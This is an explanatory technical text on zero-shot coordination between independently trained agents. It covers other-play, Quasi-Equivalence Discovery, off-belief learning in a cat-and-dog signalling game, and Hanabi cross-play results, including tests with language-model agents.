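A designer can't always count on each message taking a different amount of energy to send. Bullard and colleagues later gave the example of a robot that sends messages by moving across a grid while a camera sees where it stops. Each step takes energy, so squares at the same distance take the same energy to reach, even though the camera can tell them apart.

Both papers model such ties with 17 messages and five intents. One message uses the least energy, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with equal energy use within each group. We can picture the robot as staying still or moving one to four steps in one of four directions.

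In the best self-play code, the robot stays put for the most common intent and moves one step in a different direction for each of the other four. There are 4! = 24 ways to match the four directions to these intents, and all of them use the same amount of energy. A camera from another run can therefore decode staying put but has to guess what each move means.

A code that works between independently trained agents has to ignore direction. The robot stays put for the most common intent, moves one step in any direction for the next, two steps for the third, and so on. If each step uses one unit of energy, the average message uses about 1.19 units, compared with 0.56 for the self-play code. Self-play therefore doesn't favor this code, but other-play does, because randomly relabelling the directions leaves distances unchanged.

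In the 2020 test with these 17 messages, the energy penalty raised the cross-play score from 0.20 to 0.35, still below the 0.44 that agents would get by always making the same guess. The penalty and the message frequencies narrowed the choice of code but did not determine a single one.

### Quasi-Equivalence Discovery

Other-play can solve this problem if the designer already knows which messages are interchangeable. In 2021, Bullard and colleagues proposed Quasi-Equivalence Discovery (QED), an algorithm that works this out from the results of training. They reasoned that a designer doesn't need every symmetry of the game, only those that turn one best code into another, incompatible one. If several training runs each find a best code, comparing the runs should reveal those symmetries.

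The algorithm keeps a list of relabellings. At the start, the list contains only the relabelling that changes nothing. QED then repeats these steps:

1. Train several pairs independently with other-play, using the relabellings on the list, and aim for the best possible policies. In the first round, this is ordinary self-play.
2. Compare the pairs' average self-play and cross-play scores. If they agree to within a small tolerance, stop and return one of the pairs.
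3. Otherwise, take every two pairs i and j and look for a relabelling φ that turns j's policies into i's.
4. Add φ to the list if the match is close enough, then return to step 1.

In step 3, φ consists of matrices that exchange observations and actions. The algorithm adjusts them to minimise

L(φ) = E[D(πi(a|τ) ‖ πj(φ(a)|φ(τ)))],

where a is an action, τ is the agent's history and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies match. The average runs over situations that pair i encounters, and the comparison covers both the sender and the receiver.

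Suppose one pair moves left for the second intent and right for the third, while another pair does the reverse. Swapping left and right turns one code into the other, so QED adds that swap to its list. In the next round, other-play sometimes applies the swap to one agent but not the other. A code that gives the two directions different meanings now fails half the time on those intents, so the agents have to find another way to signal them.

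One round may not be enough. Once the agents learn to treat all single steps alike, a single step can stand for only one intent. The lowest-energy code for the other three intents then uses two-step moves in different directions, which creates a new tie. Another round can remove this tie, and ideally the process continues until each distance has one meaning.

### When choosing the best runs is enough

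Bullard and colleagues compared QED with self-play and with other-play that received the correct symmetries in advance. They used the game with ten separate costs and the game with tied costs, and averaged over ten pairs:

| Method | Separate costs: self-play | Separate costs: cross-play | Tied costs: self-play | Tied costs: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest intent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
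| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best tenth of runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play with known symmetries | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Ordinary self-play did poorly with unfamiliar partners in both games, and its cross-play scores varied widely, with spreads of 0.29 and 0.22. In the game with separate costs, keeping only the best tenth of the runs solved the problem completely. A designer can do this without knowing anything about the other designers' agents. Only one code is optimal, so all designers who select strictly enough end up with it.

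The same selection can't distinguish among the 24 equally good codes in the game with tied costs. A rough calculation, which Bullard and colleagues don't include, predicts how well strangers should do. Assume that every selected run has found a best self-play code and that all 24 are equally likely. Two runs always agree on the commonest intent, which accounts for 44% of rounds. For each of the other intents, they agree with probability ¼, by the same reasoning that gives 1/K for a free channel with K messages. The expected cross-play score is

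0.44 + 0.56/4 = 0.58.

The measured score was 0.57, with a spread of 0.11. The close match suggests that selection had removed most of the bad runs and that the remaining failures came from ties. Better training wouldn't help, because the runs had already found protocols that meet the self-play objective.

QED raised cross-play accuracy to 0.93, matching the score of other-play when it is given the correct symmetries. Its self-play accuracy was also 0.93, so its agents did as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own. That is slightly below the 0.96 self-play accuracy of the selected self-play runs, and QED's agents also use more energy under the distance code.

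### Taking away cost or frequency

The researchers also ran QED on the 17-message game without the energy cost, without the unequal frequencies, or without either. These are the cross-play scores:

| | Equally common intents | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Always guessing the commonest intent | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The results follow the same pattern as in the two-target game. The agents did no better than chance with energy costs alone, and with unequal frequencies alone they did worse than if they had always made the same guess.

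Bullard and colleagues attribute the three low scores to QED putting all messages into one interchangeable class. This grouping is correct when messages need no energy. When messages need different amounts of energy but intents are equally common, swapping the intents of two messages still leaves the average energy use unchanged. Different runs can therefore find equally good codes in which a low-energy message and a high-energy one have swapped intents. A relabelling that turns one code into the other swaps messages that need different amounts of energy, and once it is on QED's list, the agents can no longer use that difference.

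### Can designers invent a cost?

When messages use no energy, designers might consider adding a similar penalty to get the same benefit. Bullard and colleagues warn that auxiliary losses such as entropy penalties don't allow zero-shot coordination without further assumptions. Designers choose those losses, whereas an energy cost is part of the environment and everyone can know about it.

A designer's choice can in principle help, since designers may agree on an algorithm. The strong entropy bonus that Forkel and colleagues studied can make separate runs compatible by bringing them to the same policy, but that policy respects all the game's symmetries. If messages take no energy to send, the sender must then use every message equally often for each target, so the messages carry no information.

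Assigning made-up penalties to the messages, such as 0 for message 1 and 0.1 for message 2, would distinguish them. But the designers would have to agree on which message is message 1, and if they can do that, they might as well agree on the code directly.

Designers must also decide how much a unit of energy counts against a correct guess. The 2021 experiments used a weight of 0.3. Designers don't have to choose exactly the same weight. In the two-target game, any energy cost between 0 and 1 leads to the same best code. But a designer who sets the weight too high may get agents that never send the high-energy messages that a partner with a lower weight would still use.

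### Limits of the method

The 2021 experiments are small, with five intents and messages that are each a single action. The sender and receiver are networks with no hidden layer that take one input for each intent or message, so they amount to adjustable tables of probabilities. The researchers could calculate the exact gradient instead of estimating it from sampled rounds. They didn't apply QED to the robot arm, where movements vary continuously and swapping two messages is no longer a simple permutation. Muglich and colleagues later used a different method to learn relabellings in larger games.

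The number of distinct energy costs also limits what strangers can communicate. When messages have the same cost, a receiver that doesn't know the sender can tell only which cost group a message belongs to. The test game had five cost groups, just enough for its five intents. With only two groups, a receiver could be right at most 66% of the time (44% + 22%, the probabilities of the two most common intents), however many messages there were.

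Both agents must also rank the messages by energy and the intents by frequency in the same order. Suppose two robots have different bodies, and the movement that is easy for one is hard for the other. In the two-target game, each designer would train the code that is best for their own robot, and the two codes would be opposites, so every guess would be wrong. The same thing would happen if the robots had the same body but one designer had misjudged which intent was more common. In the experiments, all agents trained with the same energy requirements and intent frequencies, so they didn't face this problem.

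Bullard and colleagues did not test separate implementations of QED either. The test by Wolski and colleagues covered only other-play. Designers who use QED also have to choose how many runs to compare, how many to keep and how close a match must be before a relabelling goes on the list. Bullard and colleagues tried different values and chose to keep the best tenth.

That selection matters because QED can learn false symmetries from runs that didn't find a best code. For example, one run might use three steps for the fourth intent and four for the fifth, while another does the reverse. Swapping three-step and four-step moves turns one code into the other, so QED may add this swap to its list of symmetries. Other-play then trains the agents to treat these moves alike, so agents that haven't trained together can no longer use the difference in energy to tell the two intents apart. In ordinary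 self-play, the second run's mistake would only have wasted a little energy.

QED has no step for removing a relabelling from the list, and its stopping rule doesn't detect the error. The rule checks whether self-play and cross-play scores agree, and they also agree when the agents have stopped communicating. To notice the error, a designer would have to compare the final score with the score from constant guessing or from the best self-play runs.

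## The cat-and-dog game: an arbitrary signal or a costly reveal

Energy costs help strangers communicate by ranking messages that would otherwise be interchangeable. In some games, the sender can also incur a cost to show the receiver the target, which requires no shared code. The sender must then choose between a free signal that a stranger may misread and a costly reveal that any competent partner will understand.

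### The game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues reduced this choice to a small game in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A wall hides it from Bob. Alice has four options:

- She can turn a light on, which is free.
- She can leave the light off, which is also free.
- She can remove the wall for a cost of 5, so that Bob sees the pet.
- She can leave, which ends the game and earns 1.

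If Alice stays, Bob either guesses "cat" or "dog" or leaves for a reward of 0.5. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice and Bob share all costs and rewards.

The light is a free channel with two messages, so it allows two perfect codes. In the lantern game, agents with opposite codes merely failed to score, but here they lose 10 points every time. The expected scores are:

| Plan | With the partner from training | With a partner from another run |
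|---|---|---|
| Use the light as a code | 10 | 10 or −10, averaging 0 |
| Remove the wall | 5 | 5, if Bob names the pet he sees |
| Alice leaves | 1 | 1 |

Self-play favours the light because it is the only option that earns 10. Agents that remove the wall earn only 5, but they don't need to know their partner's code.

Other-play also favours removing the wall. Forkel and colleagues show that swapping the cat with the dog, and Bob's two guesses with each other, is a symmetry of the game. This swap turns each light code into the other, so a light code has an other-play score of (10 − 10)/2 = 0. Removing the wall scores 5 with or without the swap.

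### When a free signal is worth the risk

Suppose that Bob always guesses, and that he has the same light code as Alice with probability q. Signalling then earns

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which exceeds 5 only if q is above 3/4. An Alice who knows that 80% of Bobs take "on" to mean a cat should therefore use the light. If designers choose their codes independently, they need a larger majority: more than about 85% must choose the same code before two of them match over three quarters of the time.

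The threshold depends on the penalty for revealing. Forkel and colleagues studied versions in which removing the wall carries a penalty of 3 or 8. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) describes a version with a red or blue card. A right guess earns $5 and a wrong one costs nothing. Alice can send a number for free or show the card for $1.

| Version | Shared code | Two independent codes, on average | Revealing | Signalling is better if q is above |
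|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall costs 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Wall costs 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Wall costs 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Showing the card costs $1 | $5 | $2.50 | $4 | 0.80 |

In the original game, Bob can leave for a reward of 0.5 instead of guessing. If he believes that the pet is a cat with probability p, guessing "cat" earns 20p − 10 on average, so he should leave unless he is more than 52.5% sure of one pet. A Bob who has no idea what the light means will therefore leave, and Alice will earn less by signaling than the 1 she could have earned by leaving. Hayler and colleagues gave this game to language models and found that the models often guess anyway.

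Removing the wall is also risky. *Off Belief Learning*, a post on Eugene Vinitsky's website, points out that Bob could look at the dog and still say "cat". If he names the pet he sees with probability r and otherwise guesses wrong, removing the wall earns 20r − 15 on average, which beats leaving only if r is above 0.8. The risk applies to partners trained by self-play because once a pair has settled on a light code, Alice stops removing the wall, and Bob gets no further practice at naming a pet in plain view. He may have learned to do this earlier in training, but his self-play score would be 10 whether or not he had.

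### Treating the past as random

In self-play, Bob should interpret the light based on when Alice turns it on, and Alice should decide when to turn it on based on how Bob will interpret it.

Off-belief learning (OBL) removes this circularity. It starts from a fixed policy π0, usually one that chooses every action with equal probability, and trains a new policy π1. Each policy covers both agents, and the subscript counts levels of training. The agents interpret past actions as if π0 had chosen them, but plan ahead assuming that both agents will follow π1.

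Let τ be what an agent has seen and done, and h a full history of the game, including the parts hidden from that agent. The counterfactual value of τ is

V[π0→π1](τ) = Σ P(h | τ, π0) · V[π1](h),

summed over all histories h. P(h | τ, π0) is the probability of h given what the agent has seen, if π0 had chosen every action so far. V[π1](h) is the expected future reward when both agents follow π1 from h onwards. In ordinary self-play, π1 would appear in both places.

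To choose an action a, the agent needs the corresponding value for each action:

Q(τ, a) = Σ P(h | τ, π0) · (R(h, a) + E[V[π1](h′)]),

where R is the immediate reward and h′ is the history after the action. The new policy then chooses actions with probabilities

π1(a | τ) = exp(Q(τ, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(τ, a′)/T).

The temperature T sets how much the policy randomises. As T approaches 0, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest value.

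We can solve the cat-and-dog game this way by starting with Bob, who moves last. He assumes that Alice acted at random:

| Bob observes | Probability of a cat | Value of guessing "cat" | Value of guessing "dog" | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 1 | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| the dog | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| light on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| light off | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a low temperature, Bob names the pet if he can see it and leaves if he sees only the light. Alice plans for this Bob, so she removes the wall, which earns her −5 + 10 = 5. Leaving would earn her 1, and either setting of the light would earn her 0.5.

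Bob's belief about Alice is false, since she doesn't act at random, but it does no harm here because he doesn't need to know why the wall came down. Meta AI describes the same process from Alice's side. She may start training with a code of her own, but Bob's guesses don't depend on the numbers she sends, so she learns that it is better to pay to show the card.

### Why there is only one answer

The main theorem in *Off-Belief Learning* is that for any π0 and any temperature above zero, there is exactly one policy π1. As in the calculation above, we can work backwards from the last move. At each move, the beliefs come from π0, which is fixed, and the future rewards come from moves we have already solved. Every action therefore has a single value, and the temperature formula turns those values into a single set of probabilities.

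At a temperature of exactly zero, agents from different runs could choose differently between two equally good actions. With a positive temperature, Alice uses "on" and "off" equally often for each pet because the two actions have the same value, so no code can develop from an arbitrary choice between them.

Two designers who use the same π0 and temperature and solve the equations exactly get the same policy. Their cross-play score therefore equals their self-play score, and neither designer has to list the game's symmetries.

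The theorem alone doesn't rule out arbitrary codes. Suppose that in π0, Alice turns the light on for cats and leaves it off for dogs. Bob then takes "on" to mean a cat, Alice benefits from signaling that way, and π1 is a light code that scores 10. But designers who agreed on this π0 would already have agreed on the code.

Another theorem addresses this problem by showing that if π0 ignores private information, such as which pet Alice sees, OBL produces an optimal grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero. Grounded information is what an observation reveals regardless of the partner's policy. Seeing a cat gives grounded information about the pet, but seeing whether the light is on does not. An optimal grounded policy takes the best action given only grounded information, assuming that both agents will keep acting this way. The uniform random policy can serve as π0 because it ignores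 private information. It also gives every action a nonzero probability, so Bob's belief is well defined whatever he sees.

A grounded Alice doesn't always reveal the pet. Suppose 60% of the pets are cats. A Bob who sees only the light guesses "cat", because that earns 2 on average and leaving earns 0.5. Alice can rely on this guess, so she keeps the wall when she sees a cat and earns 10. When she sees a dog, she removes the wall and earns 5, for an overall average of 8.

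OBL and other-play also choose different policies in this variant. If turning the light on costs 0.1 as well, no symmetry remains, and the best code is to turn it on only for dogs. Other-play would choose that code, which scores 9.96, while OBL's policy still scores 8. But the opposite code scores 9.94 in self-play, so a training run that ends just 0.02 below the optimum could produce an agent that fails completely with partners it didn't train with.

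### Ten runs of each method

*Off-Belief Learning* compares self-play, OBL and cognitive hierarchies in this game through cross-play matrices of ten runs each. The methods lead to these outcomes:

| Method | What Alice does | Score within a run | Score between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | uses the light | 10 | 10 or −10 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level one | leaves | 1 | 1 |
| OBL, level one | removes the wall | 5 | 5 |

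With only ten self-play runs, the average between runs needn't be 0. If five runs learned each code, each run would be paired with four others that use its own code and five that use the opposite one, for an average of −1.1.

Cognitive hierarchies are closely related to the k-level reasoning that failed in the lever game. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines a cognitive hierarchy as one in which each level learns the best response to a mixture of all the levels below it, while in k-level reasoning each level responds only to the level directly below.

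Like OBL, a cognitive hierarchy starts from a random policy, but it uses that policy to predict what the partner will do next. A level-one Alice expects Bob to choose at random among "cat", "dog" and leaving, even when he can see the pet, so she expects his move to earn (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 = 0.17 on average. Using the light therefore earns 0.17 and removing the wall earns −4.83, so she leaves for 1. OBL assumes that only past actions were random, so an OBL Alice can expect Bob to act competently.

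Cognitive hierarchies would do better in this comparison one level higher. A level-one Bob has learned to name a pet he sees, so an Alice who expects him should remove the wall. If she expects a mix of level-one Bobs and Bobs who act at random, she should remove it only when more than 59% are level-one. K-level reasoning has a further problem. A level-two Bob trains only with level-one Alices, who always leave, so he never gets to move and never learns to name the pet.

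Forkel and colleagues' method, which adds a large bonus for unpredictable behaviour, can fail for the same reason as the level-one hierarchy. In their versions of the game, Alice and Bob can each leave for a reward of 1. When the penalty for removing the wall was 3, the agents learned to remove it and scored 7 in every run with a suitable bonus. When the penalty was 8, any bonus large enough to prevent light codes also made Alice leave, although removing the wall would have earned 2. With a penalty of 8, removing the wall is worthwhile only if a Bob who always guesses is right more than 95% of the time, compared with 70% for a penalty of 3. The bonus keeps Bob too unpredictable to reach 95% during training.

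### Simultaneous moves

The uniqueness theorem requires the agents to take turns. If they move at the same time, the value of each action depends on the partner's current action, which π1 has not yet determined.

In one simple game, two agents each pull one of two identical levers and score 1 if they match. They have no past actions to reinterpret, so OBL amounts to self-play with added randomness. At temperatures below 0.5, the equations have three solutions. Both agents pull at random in one, both favour the first lever in another, and both favour the second lever in the third, so separate runs can again end up with incompatible conventions.

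### Higher levels

A designer can run OBL again with π1 in place of π0 to get a policy π2, and so on. Agents then interpret past actions as those of a grounded player, so they can infer something about why that player chose them. Meta AI presents this as a way to build more complex communication from a shared starting point.

Every level is unique in theory, but runs diverged at higher levels. In two-player Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores was small. Fourth-level agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

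In the cat-and-dog game, a small error at one level can change what the next level learns. A level-one Alice nearly always removes the wall, so training provides little evidence about how she uses the light. Suppose that, through a small error, one run's Alice turns it on for 0.3% of cats and 0.2% of dogs. A level-two Bob who sees the light on infers a 0.6 probability that the pet is a cat, and guesses "cat". Alice can then earn 10 by turning the light on for every cat. A run with the opposite error would learn to use the same signal for dogs. Exact calculation would prevent this, because Alice would use the light equally often for both pets.

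Such errors are hard to avoid in large games. Following the formula directly would mean playing π0 up to some move and π1 afterwards, but a random π0 rarely reaches the interesting positions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues therefore also developed a version in which agents play π1 while a belief model generates a past that fits what the agent has seen and that π0 could have produced. The agent learns from a simulated continuation of this past. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the belief model's estimates can be poor because it has to handle situations that differ from those it trained on.

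Designers who use OBL must also agree on π0, the temperature and the number of levels. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether cross-play between seeds predicts how well separate implementations of OBL would work together.

### What happens to the free channel

OBL scores 5 because the wall option gives Alice a way to communicate besides the light. Without that option, she would leave for 1. OBL doesn't make the light useful to strangers, because at level one, a single message on a free channel still carries no information about which of two equally likely pets is present.

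Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) use this property in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their maze, a receiver must leave through the correct one of two exits, and only a sender in another room knows which it is. The two can communicate only through phone booths, which they first have to find. Lo and colleagues use OBL for the search, with an added reward for reaching places where one agent's actions can affect what the other observes, so the agents find the booths without coming to prefer any message. The researchers then switch to a different learning method that lets the pair give the messages meanings, and the resulting code could still differ between runs.

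OBL can also lose points by ignoring conventions formed during play. Suppose Alice and Bob play several rounds, with a new pet each time, and both learn the result of each guess. Alice could use the light from the start. Bob's first guess would earn 0 on average, but he would learn from the result which pet she had signalled, and if she kept her code, every later round would earn 10. Over n rounds this gives 10(n − 1) points, compared with 5n for removing the wall each time, so signalling is better if they play at least three rounds. A level-one OBL Bob would never learn the code. Hayler and colleagues accept such missed opportunities because an agent that relies on a convention its partner doesn't share can fail catastrophically.

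## The card game Hanabi: does cross-play predict success with other partners?

In theory, off-belief learning leads every run to the same policy, so agents from different runs should work well together. Designers usually also want their agents to work well with people, or with agents that others trained differently. The cooperative card game Hanabi is a good test of whether success with the first kind of partner predicts success with the second, because researchers have paired the same agents with both.

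### Hints and conventions

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The players build one stack per colour in order of rank, and the score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses a hint token to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team has eight tokens and can recover them by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game, usually with a score of zero.

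The rules give each hint a literal meaning. If Alice tells Bob that a card is green, it is green whatever conventions they use, so the hint carries grounded information. Conventions can give the hint an additional meaning. If they name a card's colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play it", and Bob doesn't need a second hint about the rank.

Hayler and colleagues show how such an addition made two language models fail in a small version of the game with a single life. GPT 5.2 held a red 1 that it could play and a yellow 1 that was useless, because a yellow 1 was already on the table. An earlier hint had marked the yellow card as a 1. Gemini 3 Pro then hinted "1" again, which marked both cards, and expected GPT 5.2 to play the newly marked red one. GPT 5.2 assumed that hints only mark cards worth playing, a convention many human players call "Good Touch", and played the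 yellow card.

### Cross-play scores depend on the whole program

In Hanabi, other-play relabels the five colours at random, which leaves the rules unchanged. It can't relabel the ranks, because players have to play them in order. Hu and colleagues added other-play to a self-play algorithm called the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They also tried an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether a card is playable or safe to discard. For each method they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each:

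| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The auxiliary task raised cross-play more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on grounded information. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with other-play alone, but more complex ones developed different strategies. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play doesn't prevent this, because the convention treats all colours alike.

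Other researchers have gained less from other-play. Muglich and colleagues added it to a different algorithm, independent PPO, and the cross-play score rose only from 4.02 to 8.61. Yu and colleagues added it to three algorithms, and the average cross-play score fell each time, by one to about two standard errors. A cross-play score therefore depends on the base algorithm and the network as well as the objective.

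### Partners with other conventions

*Off-Belief Learning* also pairs agents with three unfamiliar partners. The Rank Bot, trained with other-play, hints a card's rank to tell its partner to play it. The Colour Bot does roughly the same with colours, because it received an extra reward for colour hints early in training. The Clone Bot learned to imitate people using data from games on an online platform.

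| Method | Self-play | Cross-play between seeds | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
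| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The SAD row isn't directly comparable with the rest because it uses the 12 agents with mixed network designs, while the rest use five seeds per method. The other-play agents had the same network design as the off-belief agents.

Other-play agents scored 21.77 with agents from other seeds but only 8.55 with the Clone Bot, probably because other-play runs in Hanabi consistently settle on rank hints. Relabelling the colours doesn't discourage this, and pairing agents from different runs doesn't reveal it because they all rely on the same kind of hint. The problem shows up with the Colour Bot, where they scored 4.05. Their high score with the Rank Bot is little more than a second measurement of cross-play between seeds, because the Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents.

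Other-play scores higher than level-one off-belief learning in cross-play between seeds, 21.77 to 20.85, but five points lower with Clone Bot, the human-imitating partner. A designer who used cross-play to choose between the two would therefore choose wrongly for this partner. The other five rows of the table rank in the same order by cross-play score as by Clone Bot score, although three of them are levels of a single method.

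### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues had already tested their agents with people in 2020. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order. The researchers told them nothing about either agent, and used each deck once with each agent to reduce the effect of lucky deals.

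People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. These averages count the cards on the stacks even if the team lost all its lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. *Off-Belief Learning* scores such games as zero, so we can't compare 15.75 with the Clone Bot column.

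The self-play agent in this test did not obviously fail at cross-play, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. The other-play agent came from the group that averaged 22.07 on a harder test, which paired agents across seeds and network designs. Cross-play ranked the two correctly, but the difference of about one point did little to indicate how badly the self-play agent would do with people.

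### Seeds, implementations and algorithms

A new partner can be an agent trained with another seed of the same program, another implementation of the same learning rule, or a different learning rule. A human partner shares no training program with the agent. Imitation agents such as the Clone Bot can substitute for people and are easier to test with.

In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues compared cross-play between seeds with cross-play between implementations. In Yokai, other-play agents did about as well across implementations as across seeds. The researchers trained 22 implementations with eight seeds each, but left 11 out of this comparison because their self-play scores were too low. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were much weaker than the rest. To keep a few bad seeds from distorting the error estimate, they let each seed contribute only one pairing per implementation.

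The 11 remaining implementations all used networks with memory and the same base algorithm. The study also doesn't cover human partners or agents trained with other algorithms, the partners with which other-play did worst.

Yu and colleagues tested cross-play between algorithms in Hanabi. They trained ten agents with each of three self-play algorithms and tried all 900 combinations. For each, they measured how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the partner from training. This similarity predicted the score well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. This helps explain why testing with partners from other seeds can be misleading. If every run picks up the same habit, those partners resemble the training partner more than an outsider would.

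Agents don't always score best with partners trained by the same algorithm, though. Agents trained with one of the algorithms averaged 7.70 with partners from other seeds of that algorithm and 9.97 with partners from the other two algorithms. Yu and colleagues raised these averages to 11.38 and 12.14 by replacing a fifth of the partner's actions with random ones late in training. This may have made the agents depend less on one partner's exact behaviour.

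### Two ways to raise cross-play between seeds

Two more recent methods raise cross-play between seeds and don't require the designer to know the game's symmetries. Muglich and colleagues use other-play with their broader class of relabellings, called expected return symmetries, which only have to preserve the scores of the best self-play policies. In Hanabi, these can connect conventions that differ in more than the names of the colours.

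Each designer first trains six self-play policies and freezes them. The designer then swaps two actions and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still score well after the swap. Muglich and colleagues tried 64 swaps, kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score, and used them for other-play.

Forkel and colleagues instead rely on a large entropy bonus, as in their three-action game. Both methods build on independent PPO:

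| Training in two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Muglich and colleagues | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With other-play, all 120 colour relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| PPO with a small entropy bonus, Forkel and colleagues | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| PPO with a large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The two versions of ordinary PPO differ by 11 points in cross-play, so the table is better for comparing methods within a study than across studies.

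Learned relabellings can greatly reduce self-play scores in other games. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, they raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because self-play got worse.

The larger entropy bonus barely hurt performance in two-player Hanabi, and it helped even more with additional players. Cross-play scores rose from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four. An earlier version of Forkel and colleagues' paper claimed that training with noisy gradient estimates would also reach a single policy, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof. The corrected proof covers only exact, continuous gradient updates to a table of probabilities, so the evidence for neural networks in Hanabi is experimental. In Yokai, the gap between self-play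 and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

### A cheap proxy or a target

Forkel and colleagues chose the bonus size based on cross-play scores, then trained new seeds to check that the result wasn't luck. This confirmed that the runs were compatible with each other, but couldn't show whether they would play well with other partners. Chirra and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with two further kinds of partner: a pair of bots trained on human games, and a bot, written by Hanabi players, that follows a published set of conventions.

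| Agent | Cross-play between seeds | With human-trained bots | With convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, small entropy bonus | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, original version, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, PPO version, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
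| The same, with the conventions in writing | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The larger entropy bonus raised cross-play scores between seeds by almost nine points but did not raise scores with the human-trained bots. Those scores appeared to drop from 13.60 to 11.64, but the drop is uncertain because the first figure has a standard error of 1.54. The two versions of off-belief learning differ by only half a point in cross-play but by almost five with the human-trained bots. The versions also differ in level and base algorithm, so the gap may not be due to implementation alone, but it suggests that the reassuring result for other-play in Yokai may not carry over.

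The language models' programs did worse between seeds than the best trained agents and much better with the convention-following bot. Their advantage with that bot has little to do with the training objective, because the models could recall most of these conventions before being given any written instructions. The agent in the last row combines both approaches. It is a neural network trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves that GPT-6 Astra's program would make, and it had the best scores with both kinds of bot.

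Hu and colleagues defend cross-play between seeds as an easy-to-run proxy for success with other partners. They argue that if agents from one method can't work with each other, they are unlikely to work with agents from another method, let alone with people. The two-message game supports this. Suppose a fraction q of runs end with one code, and all outside partners use that code. The success rate with those partners is q, and the expected cross-play score is q² + (1 − q)². A method that succeeds with them 90% of the time therefore has an expected cross-play score of 0.82. But if q is 0, all the runs use the opposite code, so cross-play is perfect even though every meeting with an outside partner fails.

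A low cross-play score is therefore a good reason to reject a method, but a high score is only weak evidence that it will work with other partners. Chirra and colleagues likewise call high cross-play necessary but not sufficient. The score becomes less useful as researchers optimise it, because a method can raise it by making its runs more alike without making them more like other partners. With scores already at 24.4 out of 25, there is also almost no room left to distinguish between methods.

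### How far people read between the lines

The scores don't show which conventions an agent lacks. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much less often plays fail than the literal content of the hints would predict. Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1, and the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. After ruling out the cards in view, the player is left with eight copies that the hidden card could be. Three of them would fit on a stack, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of this probability over all the cards played, minus the share of plays that actually failed.

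| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
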